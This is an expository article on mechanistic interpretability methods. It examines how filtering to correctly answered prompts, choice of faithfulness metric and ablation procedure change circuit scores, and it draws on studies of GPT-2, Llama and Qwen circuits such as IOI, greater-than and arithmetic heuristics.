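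In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the average ratio for the IOI circuit was substantially higher than the ratio of averages. On a few prompts, the circuit's logit difference was tens of thousands of percent of the model's, probably because the model gave the two names nearly equal logits. For example, a circuit with a logit difference of 3 scores 30,000% if the model's is 0.01.

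The average ratio can be higher than the ratio of averages even without such extremes. If the model scores 2 on one prompt and 6 on another, and the circuit scores 3.6 on both, the ratio of averages is 0.9 and the average ratio is 1.2. The average ratio is higher because the circuit's score is 80% above the model's on the prompt where the model is less confident, and only 40% below it on the other.

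When the baseline is zero, a filter that requires a positive logit difference removes every prompt with a negative denominator. It keeps prompts with a very small positive difference, like the one with +0.01, which only a minimum margin would remove.

In the animacy study, the denominator of the faithfulness ratio for each pair of prompts is the score on the first prompt minus the score on the second. A pair passes the filter only if the first score is above zero and the second is below it, so the denominator is positive for every retained pair, but it can still be very small. For the pair about a program being reviewed or encrypted, it is 0.053 in Qwen 3 4B, so an error of that size in the circuit's score changes the ratio by 1. However, only 46 of Qwen's 4,300 retained pairs have a denominator of 0.5 or less.

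Researchers don't need a success filter to keep these denominators positive. A minimum margin is enough, because the margin is the denominator.

### Ten prompts with and without the filter

The filter can move two faithfulness scores in opposite directions, as in this invented example. The baseline is 0. A model has a logit difference of +4 on eight prompts and −2 on two, because one component subtracts 6 on those two. A circuit without that component gives +3.6 on all ten prompts.

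Over the ten prompts, the circuit averages 3.6 and the model averages 2.8, so the ratio of the averages is 1.29. The ratio is 0.9 on each of the eight prompts the model answers correctly and −1.8 on each of the two it answers incorrectly, so the average of the ratios is 0.36. The circuit and the model rank the same answer higher on eight of the ten prompts, so they agree on 80%.

A success filter removes the two failures. Both ratios are then 0.90, and agreement is 100%. The filter lowers the ratio of averages and raises the average ratio, bringing both closer to 1.

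The circuit gets all ten prompts right, so its accuracy is 100% with or without the filter. On the full set, it is more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain. The filter keeps only the prompts the model gets right, so on those the circuit's accuracy equals its rate of agreement with the model.

Now suppose another circuit includes the omitted component, which still subtracts 6 on the two failures. This circuit scores +3.6 on the eight successes and −2.4 on the failures, so it makes the same mistakes as the model.

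| Score | Component left out, all ten prompts | Component included, all ten prompts | Either circuit, eight successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of averages | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Average ratio | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Agreement with the model | 80% | 100% | 100% |

On the filtered prompts, the two circuits have identical scores, so researchers who prefer small circuits would choose the one without the component. On all ten prompts, the circuit with the component scores better on agreement and the average ratio. It also does better on the ratio of averages if researchers look for the score closest to 1. If they look for the highest score, they will choose the circuit without the component, which doesn't reproduce the model's failures.

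### When "inflates" is the right word

For agreement, the effect of the filter follows from a simple rule. Let *r* be the retention rate, *a* the circuit's agreement with the model on the prompts the model gets right, and *b* its agreement on the prompts the model gets wrong. Then

overall agreement = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

A study that uses a success filter reports *a*, the rate at which the circuit agrees with the model on prompts the model answers correctly. If the model answers a fraction *r* of all prompts correctly, and the circuit agrees with it at rate *b* on the rest, then *a* exceeds the overall agreement rate by (1 − *r*) × (*a* − *b*). The filter therefore inflates the score when the circuit matches the model less often on failures than on successes, and leaves it unchanged when the two rates are equal.

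On the standard IOI task, *r* is so high that a filter would have raised agreement by less than 0.8 percentage points for any of the four circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested.

The possible effect is much larger in the animacy study, where the filter kept 45.11% of Qwen's pairs. Punzo and colleagues report that their circuit for Qwen has an accuracy of 97% on retained pairs, which is also its agreement with the model. Its agreement across all pairs would be about 44% (0.4511 × 97%) if it disagreed with the model on every discarded pair, and about 99% if it agreed on all of them. The gap between these limits is 1 − *r*, or 55 percentage points, so readers can calculate it from the retention rate alone.

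These limits are illustrative rather than exact, because the 97% leaves out the 500 retained pairs that Punzo and colleagues used to find the circuit, all of which had a margin above 0.5.

There is also no reason to expect the lowest value. A pair fails the filter if the model gets even one of its two prompts wrong, so the circuit might match the model on many failed pairs. If it agreed with the model on failures as rarely as the four IOI circuits did (11.4% to 41.7%), overall agreement would be between 50% and 67%. But those circuits are from a different model and task.

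Punzo and colleagues also used the filtered score to choose which circuit to report, taking the smallest one they tested whose faithfulness reached 0.85. For Qwen, that circuit had 1.74% of the model's connections and a faithfulness of 0.856. If including the prompts Qwen answered incorrectly had lowered that score by even 0.007, the rule would have selected a larger circuit.

The filter often does not inflate the ratio of averages. In the ten-prompt example, the circuits reach 0.90 of the model's score on the successes. A circuit that also reached 0.90 of the model's score on the failures would score −1.8 there, and the filter would leave its ratio unchanged. The filter lowers the ratio for a circuit that scores above −1.8 on the failures and raises it for one that scores below −1.8.

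The filter therefore lowers the ratio of averages for a circuit that answers correctly where the model fails. The circuit still looks better to anyone who regards 1 as the ideal, because its score moves from 1.29 to 0.90, which is closer to 1. In that case it's clearer to say that the filter hides a mismatch than that it inflates the score.

### A formula in which the model always scores 1

Nikankin and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B, averaged over the four operations. They use the formula above, but score each prompt by dividing the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token. If the right answer has a logit of 18 and the top token has 20, the score is 0.9.

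Because of their success filter, the right answer is the model's top token on every prompt, so the full model's score is always 1. The formula becomes

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With the filter applied, the faithfulness formula no longer includes the full model and measures how close the circuit comes to putting the right answer first. This is the same as measuring how close the circuit comes to the model only because the filter has removed every prompt the model gets wrong.

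The filter also keeps the faithfulness score from exceeding 1 as long as the highest logit is positive, because no answer can have a higher logit than the top token. Without the filter, the score can exceed 1. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the model scores 0.9 on a prompt it gets wrong. A circuit that puts the right answer first would get a faithfulness score of (1 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.25, while a circuit that also scores 0.9 would get 1.

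A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't show how often the circuit answers correctly. With a baseline of 0.5, for example, it corresponds to an average circuit score of 0.98. The circuit might put the right answer first on most prompts and do badly on a few. It might also score 0.98 on every prompt, in which case the right answer would never come first and the circuit would never agree with the model. (The score also changes if the same number is added to every logit, even though this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged: 18/20 is 0.90, but 38/40 is 0.95.)

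Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the circuit accounts for 96% of the entire model's performance. That claim fits their purpose of finding the components behind correct answers. But the filter keeps only prompts the model answers correctly, which sets the model's performance at 1, so the 96% applies only to those prompts. It would be the same whether the model failed on 5% of the candidate prompts or on 70%.

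### Rewarding performance or closeness

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to know whether a circuit helps the model do the task well, and others want to find every component that affects its performance, including those that lower it. Some studies mix the two, for instance by searching for all influential components and then treating a higher score as better. MIB therefore has a separate measure for each purpose.

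Both measures use a series of circuits instead of a single one. A method for finding circuits ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then plots faithfulness against size:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. It rewards circuits that produce a strong preference for the right answer, and higher is better.
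- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. It penalises circuits for scoring either above or below the full model, and 0 is best.

Because size runs from 0 to 1, CPR is the average faithfulness over all sizes. If faithfulness stayed at 0 until circuits contained half the connections, then rose in a straight line to 1, CPR would be 0.25 and CMD 0.75. Randomly chosen circuits get exactly these values for GPT-2 small on IOI.

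A CPR above 1 means the circuits, on average, favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The highest value Mueller and colleagues report is 3.20, for Gemma-2 2B on IOI. They built the circuits for CPR from the connections with the highest positive scores, which leaves out connections that work against the right answer.

The circuits scored on CMD consist of the connections with the largest effects in either direction. With them, the same ranking method gets a nearly perfect CMD of 0.04 on the same model and task. These circuits can't be the ones with a CPR of 3.20, because a series of circuits whose faithfulness averages 3.20 has an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20.

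Failed prompts can't explain the 3.20, because Gemma ranks the right name above the wrong one on almost every IOI prompt. The likely explanation is that some components weaken the model's preference for the right name even when it answers correctly, like the two heads in the original IOI circuit that lower that name's score. A success filter doesn't remove this effect. In the animacy study, one Llama circuit reached a faithfulness of 1.54 after filtering when the answers were proper names.

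That search also shows that a faithfulness close to 1 doesn't guarantee agreement with the model. A smaller circuit for Llama had a faithfulness of 0.97 but gave the right answer on only 81% of the test pairs, while the circuit with a faithfulness of 1.54 gave it on 95%. On these figures, the smaller circuit would score better on CMD, although it agrees with the model less often.

In the ten-prompt example, the circuit without the component has a ratio of averages of 1.29, which looks good by CPR's standard but is 0.29 away from the model by CMD's. Filtering out the prompts the model gets wrong lowers the ratio to 0.90. This looks worse by CPR's standard but better by CMD's, because the circuit is now only 0.10 away from the model. The filter therefore hides the missing component most when researchers want a circuit that behaves like the model.

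In 2025, a research competition used the benchmark to compare new methods. The organisers' report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that combined the rankings from four existing techniques. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it achieved a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. Another team dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data, and its circuits did especially well on CMD.

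Arad and colleagues restricted the competition to model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy. They must have used ranked-choice scoring for IOI, because they included Llama-3.1 8B, whose greedy accuracy was only 71%. If the model answers at least 75% of prompts correctly, a success filter can raise agreement by at most 25 percentage points, compared with 55 points for Qwen's animacy circuit.

### Other choices that change the score

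How researchers ablate the rest of the model can change the score far more than a success filter would on IOI. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then tested the original IOI circuit with several variations on the procedure that had given it a score of 87%.

Ablating individual connections between components instead of whole components raised the score substantially. When the ablation was also limited to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This result is awkward for Wang and colleagues' original study, because this version of the test most closely matches the circuit they proposed.

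Replacing average activations with activations from single prompts lowered the score, although for individual connections the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every position in the sentence also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores below 0%.

The score was also higher for sentences that introduce the repeated name first ("John and Mary … John") than for those that introduce it second, and it rose with the number of reference sentences used to compute the averages.

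Miller and colleagues don't conclude that only one of these procedures is correct, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Setting activations to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must work this out as well as choose the right name. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. The two scores therefore measure performance on different tasks, and a success filter further changes what they measure by limiting the prompts.

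An average can also hide prompts on which the circuit does badly even though the model succeeds. To find such cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*: the IOI circuit, the greater-than circuit, and one that names the next argument in a Python function's documentation (the docstring task). For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactuals, making a million pairs. They measured the difference between the circuit's output and the model's with KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

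| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit's worst cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The greater-than circuit was the most robust. Even in its ten worst cases, its most probable answer matched the model's.

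A success filter would leave most of the IOI circuit's bad cases in the data. The divergence was 7.99 or more for one pair in twenty, but GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the wrong name on fewer than one in a hundred standard IOI prompts. If the error rate was similar in this data, at least four in five of those pairs involved a prompt the model answers correctly. Filtered data can therefore still reveal flaws in a circuit if researchers look at individual prompts as well as the average.

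Some of the divergence may come from the test. The researchers paired each prompt with unrelated counterfactuals, so the sentence supplying the replacement activations could mention a different object and place. Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases used the same counterfactual, a function with an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt didn't contain it. The ablated components had introduced information that the full model never receives on that prompt.

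Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this general problem context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model. When researchers replace the activations in the rest of the model, the circuit receives unfamiliar input, and its score partly reflects how well it works on that input.

Geng and colleagues tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size from the same automated search method. For most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it more often matched the full model's answers on new prompts, including the model's wrong answers. For greater-than, they counted it as better if it more often gave a valid end year. The worse circuit had the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search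 method.

In these cases, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was usually only slightly worse, by about one to two percentage points on average. The choice of ablation made a greater difference when the researchers created the pairs by editing published circuits. On the greater-than task, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were set to zero. With activations set to zero, the circuit wrongly scored as more faithful did about 26 points worse on average.

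Geng and colleagues then took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the full model's activations outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that unfamiliar input contributed to the wrong rankings. However, the test of which circuit was better also replaced activations outside the circuit with ones from other prompts, so context distortion may have affected it too.

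Their test also measures agreement without a success filter, because it counts the model's mistakes as answers the circuit should reproduce. The published IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99% of answers, but the docstring circuit agreed on only 34%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the docstring model answered about 65% of prompts correctly. If the same rate applied here, a success filter could not make the docstring circuit look accurate. Even if the circuit disagreed with the model on every prompt the model got wrong, it would agree on at most 53% of the prompts the model got right.

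## What the filter hides about failures

If researchers search for a circuit only on prompts the model answers correctly, they may never find the components behind its errors. The argument for this has two premises:

1. A component that acts only on prompts the model gets wrong has no measurable effect on prompts it gets right.
2. Methods for finding circuits keep a component only if its measured effect is large enough.

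A search over successes therefore leaves that component out, as it would the one in the ten-prompt example that acts only on failures.

A search without a filter can also miss a component that causes errors, because it averages effects over many prompts. Suppose a component lowers the logit difference by 6 on every standard IOI prompt that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and has no effect on the rest. Errors make up 0.7% of the prompts, so the component's average effect is 0.042, which is 1.2% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56. For comparison, Wang and colleagues required an effect of more than 2% when they picked out the backup heads that take over from the name movers. If errors made up 30% of the prompts, the average effect would be 1.8, which would be hard to miss.

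The argument also doesn't apply to every component that works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two "negative name mover" heads on ordinary IOI prompts, nearly all of which the model answers correctly. When they patched either head's direct contribution to the logits, the logit difference rose sharply. These heads attend to a name and lower its logit. In 98% of samples in one test, the name was among the five tokens whose logits such a head would lower most, compared with 12% for an average head. Because the heads do this even when the model answers correctly, a success filter doesn't hide them.

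### Restoring the omitted heads

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the IOI circuit reproduces so few of GPT-2 small's errors because it is missing components. The circuit came from data with very few errors. They started from the published circuit and searched 3,574 combinations of attention head and position in the sentence for ones to add. Positions included the final token and the token after the first mention of the repeated name. The search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors, and penalised unnecessary additions and lost agreement with the model on right answers. It selected 63 combinations.

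The model got 225 of 26,000 new test prompts wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors, and the extended circuit reproduced 169. Randomly chosen extensions of matched size did worse than the extended circuit, as did a control that only biased the output. This is good evidence that the original circuit lacked components that contribute to errors.

The extension also lowered agreement on right answers by 0.41 percentage points, or about 106 prompts, so the extended circuit matched the model on only about 30 more prompts overall, out of 26,000. Average agreement over all the prompts would barely rise, even though the circuit now reproduces three quarters of the errors instead of one in seven.

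Zhang and colleagues traced two of the recovered errors. On the sentence about Courtney and Sara, the restored heads change the name movers' queries, and the circuit gives "Courtney" instead of "Sara". In the other sentence, the right answer is "Katie", but the model ranks "Vanessa" higher. The restored heads change the information stored at the names, so a name mover retrieves "Katie" less strongly and a negative name mover retrieves it more strongly. Both changes favour "Vanessa". The negative name mover was already in the published circuit, but it contributed to this error only when the missing heads were restored.

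A circuit can have low agreement with the model on errors even when it contains the failure mechanism. Models often make errors when two answers have similar logits, and a small difference between the circuit and the model can then change which answer has the highest logit. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by similar logit margins.

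On the ARC Challenge science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of its right answers and 54.9% of its wrong ones. But it agreed on only 46.7% of the right answers whose margins were similar to those of the wrong answers, so close decisions can account for the whole gap. They can't account for the whole gap on IOI, where every circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested still agreed with the model more often on right answers than on wrong ones with similar margins.

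Failures also differ in how much of the usual circuit they involve. The circuit may run on a prompt that requires a different calculation, its parts may receive poor information, or the model may use entirely different components.

### The greater-than circuit in the wrong sentence

Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number below 32, but it favours numbers above 32. On sentences of this kind, Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit alone recovered more than 90% of the full model's performance. When they patched parts of the circuit, the model did better at the task, because the circuit was pushing it towards later years.

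They found the same error on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 750 BC to the year 7". Years BC count down, so the last two digits of the end year should be lower than 50, but the model again uses the greater-than circuit and favours higher numbers.

The greater-than circuit also runs when the prompt gives no reason to prefer later years. Hanna and colleagues listed years from one century in random order and had the model continue the lists. After a short list, it mostly chose a number higher than the last one. The share of lower numbers rose steadily as the lists grew longer, reaching half at 20 years. Path patching showed that the circuit was responsible for this preference for higher numbers too. Hanna and colleagues leave open why it becomes active here.

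Researchers can find every component of this failure on prompts the model answers correctly, so the omission argument doesn't apply here. But they can't tell from those prompts that the model runs the same calculation when the sentence calls for the opposite one. A success filter would remove nearly all the sentences that give the end of the war first, along with the evidence that the circuit causes errors.

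### Useful heads with poor information

Each prompt in the Colored Objects task gives a solved example, then lists three other objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested GPT-2 medium on 1,000 of these prompts. The model always answered with one of the three colours listed, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

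Merullo and colleagues did a circuit analysis despite the low accuracy. A success filter would have left them with 496 prompts, and the model may have got many of those right by luck. If it worked out the answer on about 24% of the prompts and guessed among the three colours on the rest, it would score 49.6%, and about half of its right answers would be lucky guesses.

Merullo and colleagues compared Colored Objects with IOI, a task on which GPT-2 medium ranks the right name above the wrong one every time. The two circuits share 25 of their 32 most important heads. Both use mover heads, which copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name in IOI, while content gatherer heads pass the movers information about which object the question concerns in Colored Objects. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the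 question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance, but it stayed at 49.9% when they did the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers.

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects too, but they don't help. They attend to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example, without singling out the wrong colours. Replacing their activations improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. GPT-2 medium also has a negative mover head, which in IOI attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. In Colored Objects, it attends mostly to the first token of the prompt and has little effect.

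Merullo and colleagues therefore made these heads behave more as they do in IOI. They forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The adjustment introduced no new mistakes, so it corrected 441 of the 504 errors. It tests whether the rest of the model can answer correctly when these heads receive the right information. It can't be used to make the model more accurate on new questions, because the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads to the wrong colours.

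The result for the negative mover head is weak evidence of this. The head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours almost amounts to supplying the answer. The inhibition heads are more informative because they work mainly through the movers. After the adjustment, the movers attended less to the wrong colours and contributed roughly three times as much to the right answer on average. Merullo and colleagues had predicted both changes from the IOI circuit.

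The model still got 63 prompts wrong. Merullo and colleagues describe two sources of error besides the poor inhibition signal. One mover head responds too strongly to "brown" and promotes it even when the word appears only in the solved example. The model is also sensitive to the order of the colours in the prompt.

The researchers speculate that the inhibition heads lack the right information because it arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may still be working out which object the question is about when the inhibition heads act. The diagnosis came from IOI, a task the model almost never fails. A circuit found on successes can therefore help explain failures on another task, if researchers also study that task.

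In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in seven language models that had to finish a line of Python code with one to four closing parentheses. All the models got every prompt right when the line needed one or two. The GPT-2 models got none right when it needed four, so a success filter would have left no four-parenthesis prompts to study in those models.

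Rai and colleagues checked each attention head and MLP neuron separately to see whether its direct contribution to the logits favoured the right number of parentheses. In CodeLlama-7b, one head was right almost every time for all four numbers, while the full model averaged 96%. They concluded that errors occur when less reliable components outweigh the reliable ones. To test this, they ranked the components by reliability on training prompts and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by 1.1 to 2. Some models' accuracy rose from 0% to around 100%. Unlike the Colored Objects repair, this method doesn't use the right answer to the prompt being corrected.

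But a component can seem reliable without counting parentheses. The right token is the same on every prompt that needs four, so a component that always favours four parentheses would score 100% on those prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore call a component's mechanism sound only if the component is at least 70% accurate for more than one number of parentheses. Only one head and no neurons in GPT-2 small meet this standard, so the evidence that the model already contains a good solution is much weaker than for CodeLlama.

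### When other components take over

GPT-2 small also fails on some prompts that its greater-than circuit could solve. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it should continue with a number above 32, but it repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues found that the model makes this mistake for every year they tried, and that it uses entirely different heads and MLPs from those in the greater-than circuit.

The model might be copying, since "32" followed "17" earlier in the prompt, and GPT-2 small has heads that continue repeated sequences this way. But "17" also occurs twice in the sentence about how long the war lasted, and there the model gives a later year. Copying alone therefore wouldn't explain why the greater-than circuit determines the output in one sentence and not in the other. Hanna and colleagues publish the model's outputs for this task but not the patching results, so readers can't tell which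 components produce the error.

They report the same switch to other components on number sequences. After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", the next number should be 05, but the model often adds one instead of two to the last year. On a descending sequence, it spreads its predictions about evenly above and below the last number.

The omission argument matters most for this kind of failure. The greater-than circuit accurately describes what the model does with the usual sentence, and it would give a good answer to "1732 is smaller than 17" if the model used it, but nothing in the circuit shows that the model does not use it there. To find the components that produce the error, researchers have to search on prompts where it occurs. Hanna and colleagues' advice on choosing tasks allows this. They recommend tasks the model can solve, but require only that it behave consistently, even if it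 is wrong.

In some errors, the right and wrong answers may compete inside the model. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) studies errors that appear when a problem requires more reasoning steps, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and other models. It describes these errors as a competition between correct and erroneous lines of reasoning, and looks for this competition both in heads that process the input and in later heads that write the answer. If both lines are also active when the model answers correctly, keeping only correct answers would not necessarily hide the erroneous line, just as it doesn't hide the negative name movers.

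### GPT-2 small and "the keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi kept the failures in their data and looked for what distinguished them. The clearest pattern was that IOI prompts about "the keys" had a failure rate of 93.3%, compared with 7.5% for the others.

They compared failures and successes using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. One of its 24,576 features for the residual stream just before layer 8 was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. This feature was automatically labeled as one for cryptographic keys. An obvious explanation was that the model confused the two meanings of "keys", and that this interfered with choosing a name.

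To test whether the feature caused the failures, Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed its contribution at every position in the 45 prompts about keys. Accuracy should have risen if it had, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. The cause may involve several features or an earlier layer, so the experiment rules out only the simplest version of the explanation.

The feature mostly detects the word "keys". It was active on 42 failures and three successes, and the 45 prompts about keys also split into 42 failures and three successes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured how well the feature predicts failure using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The feature scored 0.839. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" would score about 0.838 on the same data, so the feature adds almost no information beyond whether the word is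 present.

Other features were also candidates. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sets of prompts with four other random seeds, a different feature ranked first each time. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3% across all five sets.

The scoring also counts "the" as an error, so the model may not have confused the two names on these prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report which words the model wrote instead of the right name, but "the" is an obvious next word after "John gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the car".

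Such continuations would explain why "the keys" stands out. The other objects, including "the ball", "the gift" and "the bag", don't usually come before "to the" in this way, and the model failed on at most 16.2% of the prompts for any of them. "The" is also a strong competitor in ordinary IOI sentences, such as the TransformerLens example about a bottle of milk. Wang and colleagues' templates would rarely if ever produce this problem, because they introduce every object with "a", which doesn't fit "keys".

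Comparing the two names' logits on the 45 prompts would show whether these cases are failures of IOI. If the right name usually scores higher, most of them are not, and researchers looking for a mechanism that confuses the names would be studying the wrong prompts.

GPT-2 small sometimes gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The post *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* (2024) tested every combination of names, places and objects in the half of the original templates that mention the repeated name first, and found this error on 1.348% of about nine million prompts. The errors depended on the names, and the post singles out Lisa as one on which the model fails.

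Average accuracy can easily hide a systematic failure. The original IOI study used 100 names, so each is the right answer on about 1% of prompts. A model could fail every time the answer was "Lisa" and still be right about 99% of the time. A success filter would then remove every prompt with that answer while keeping about 99% of the dataset.

### Including errors in the search

Keeping failures in the data doesn't guarantee that a search will find their causes. Zhang and colleagues searched for a circuit in Gemma-2 2B using 1,119 ARC Challenge questions, 430 of which the model got wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers on new questions, but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors were common in this search, so rarity can't be the only reason circuits fail to reproduce them.

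Giving errors more weight in the search produces circuits that reproduce more of the model's errors but fewer of its right answers. In one experiment on IOI, Zhang and colleagues weighted an automated search so that the few errors in its data counted for half of the total. The resulting circuits reproduced 37.0% of errors on average, up from 9.3%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. In another experiment, they searched on 500 errors and 500 right answers, and the circuit reproduced 44.2% of errors and 91.4% of right answers.

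A circuit can also reproduce more errors without containing their cause. Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations outside a circuit with activations from prompts the model got wrong. The circuit then reproduced more errors, but raising the logit of the repeated name reproduced at least as many. IOI has only two possible answers, so anything that pushes the circuit towards the repeated name will match some of the model's errors. It therefore matters that the 63 additions to the published circuit did better than a simple output bias.

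*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation is useful for fixing errors only if an experiment could prove it wrong. It lists common reasons feature-based explanations fall short. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours, the same change may have different effects on similar prompts, and several features may fit the same behaviour equally well.

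Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first explanation predicted that removing the feature would restore the right names. Accuracy didn't improve in their experiment, which counted against the explanation. The explanation of the Colored Objects errors did better when tested. It predicted that redirecting the inhibition heads would both draw the mover heads' attention away from the wrong colours and improve the answers, and it did both.

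## How far a circuit found on correct answers generalises

Researchers who find a circuit on correct answers may claim that it explains the prompts they kept, that it explains the whole task, or that it shows the model has learned a general algorithm. Each claim needs different evidence, and filtered data are enough only for the first.

To support that claim, researchers have to test the circuit on new prompts that passed the same filter. Punzo and colleagues did this for their animacy circuits with about 4,000 pairs per model that they had not used to find the circuits.

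To claim that a circuit explains a whole task, researchers need a sample of all the task's prompts, including those the model gets wrong. They also need to vary the wording, because a task's name usually covers far more sentences than the dataset does. For example, "indirect object identification" describes many English sentences that don't fit Wang and colleagues' 15 templates.

A model has learned a general algorithm if its internal steps would give the right answer on any input of the relevant kind. Evidence for this must come from those steps, or from inputs on which a cruder method would fail. A circuit that explains a whole task can still be evidence against a general algorithm, if it shows that the model relies on crude methods throughout. A model may also contain a sound algorithm but make mistakes because other components outweigh it, which is one explanation for CodeLlama's errors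 with parentheses.

### Why right answers can't identify the algorithm

When a study keeps only the prompts a model answers correctly, any correct algorithm for the task matches the model's outputs on all of them, whatever the model does internally. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. The same algorithm matches none of the model's answers on the discarded prompts, because the model got those wrong.

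The exact method of adding two-digit numbers carries a one to the tens if the units digits add up to 10 or more. A shortcut carries a one only if both units digits are at least 5.

| Problem | Exact method | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 31 + 24 | 55 | 55 |
| 17 + 25 | 42 | 42 |
| 18 + 25 | 43 | 43 |
| 18 + 24 | 42 | 32 |

The shortcut never carries when it shouldn't, because two digits of at least 5 always add up to 10 or more. But it misses carries like the one in 8 + 4. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 need a carry. The shortcut misses 20 of those, so it gets 80% of all problems right.

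If a model used the shortcut, a success filter would keep 80% of the problems. The shortcut and the method children learn at school both predict every answer in the retained data, so a researcher who looked only at those answers could easily conclude that the model uses the school method. In the discarded 20%, every answer would be too low by exactly 10 and one of the two units digits being added would always be below 5, which would be strong evidence for the shortcut.

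An error doesn't prove that a model lacks the exact method. A model that adds correctly but sometimes misreads a digit would also make mistakes, though probably not these. Correct answers can also be evidence against a proposed algorithm if the algorithm doesn't produce them, as with the IOI prompts that repeat both names.

The argument also applies only to outputs. A researcher who changes the model's activations can tell the two methods apart using only problems the model solves. Both methods solve 18 + 25 and 31 + 24. Suppose the researcher knows where the model represents the units digit of the second number, and replaces the 5 from the first problem with the 4 from the second. The model then has to add 18 and 24, so it will answer 42 if it uses the exact method and 32 if it uses the shortcut.

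### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues used only correctly answered prompts to find their arithmetic circuit, yet they concluded from examining individual neurons that the models don't use a general algorithm. The circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 would have been equally compatible with the models using the method taught in school.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons of these MLPs one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation, so they analysed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately.

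Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how active each neuron was for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed simple patterns, which they call heuristics. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, such as when it is even, and often provide information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly. They call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". On "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer.

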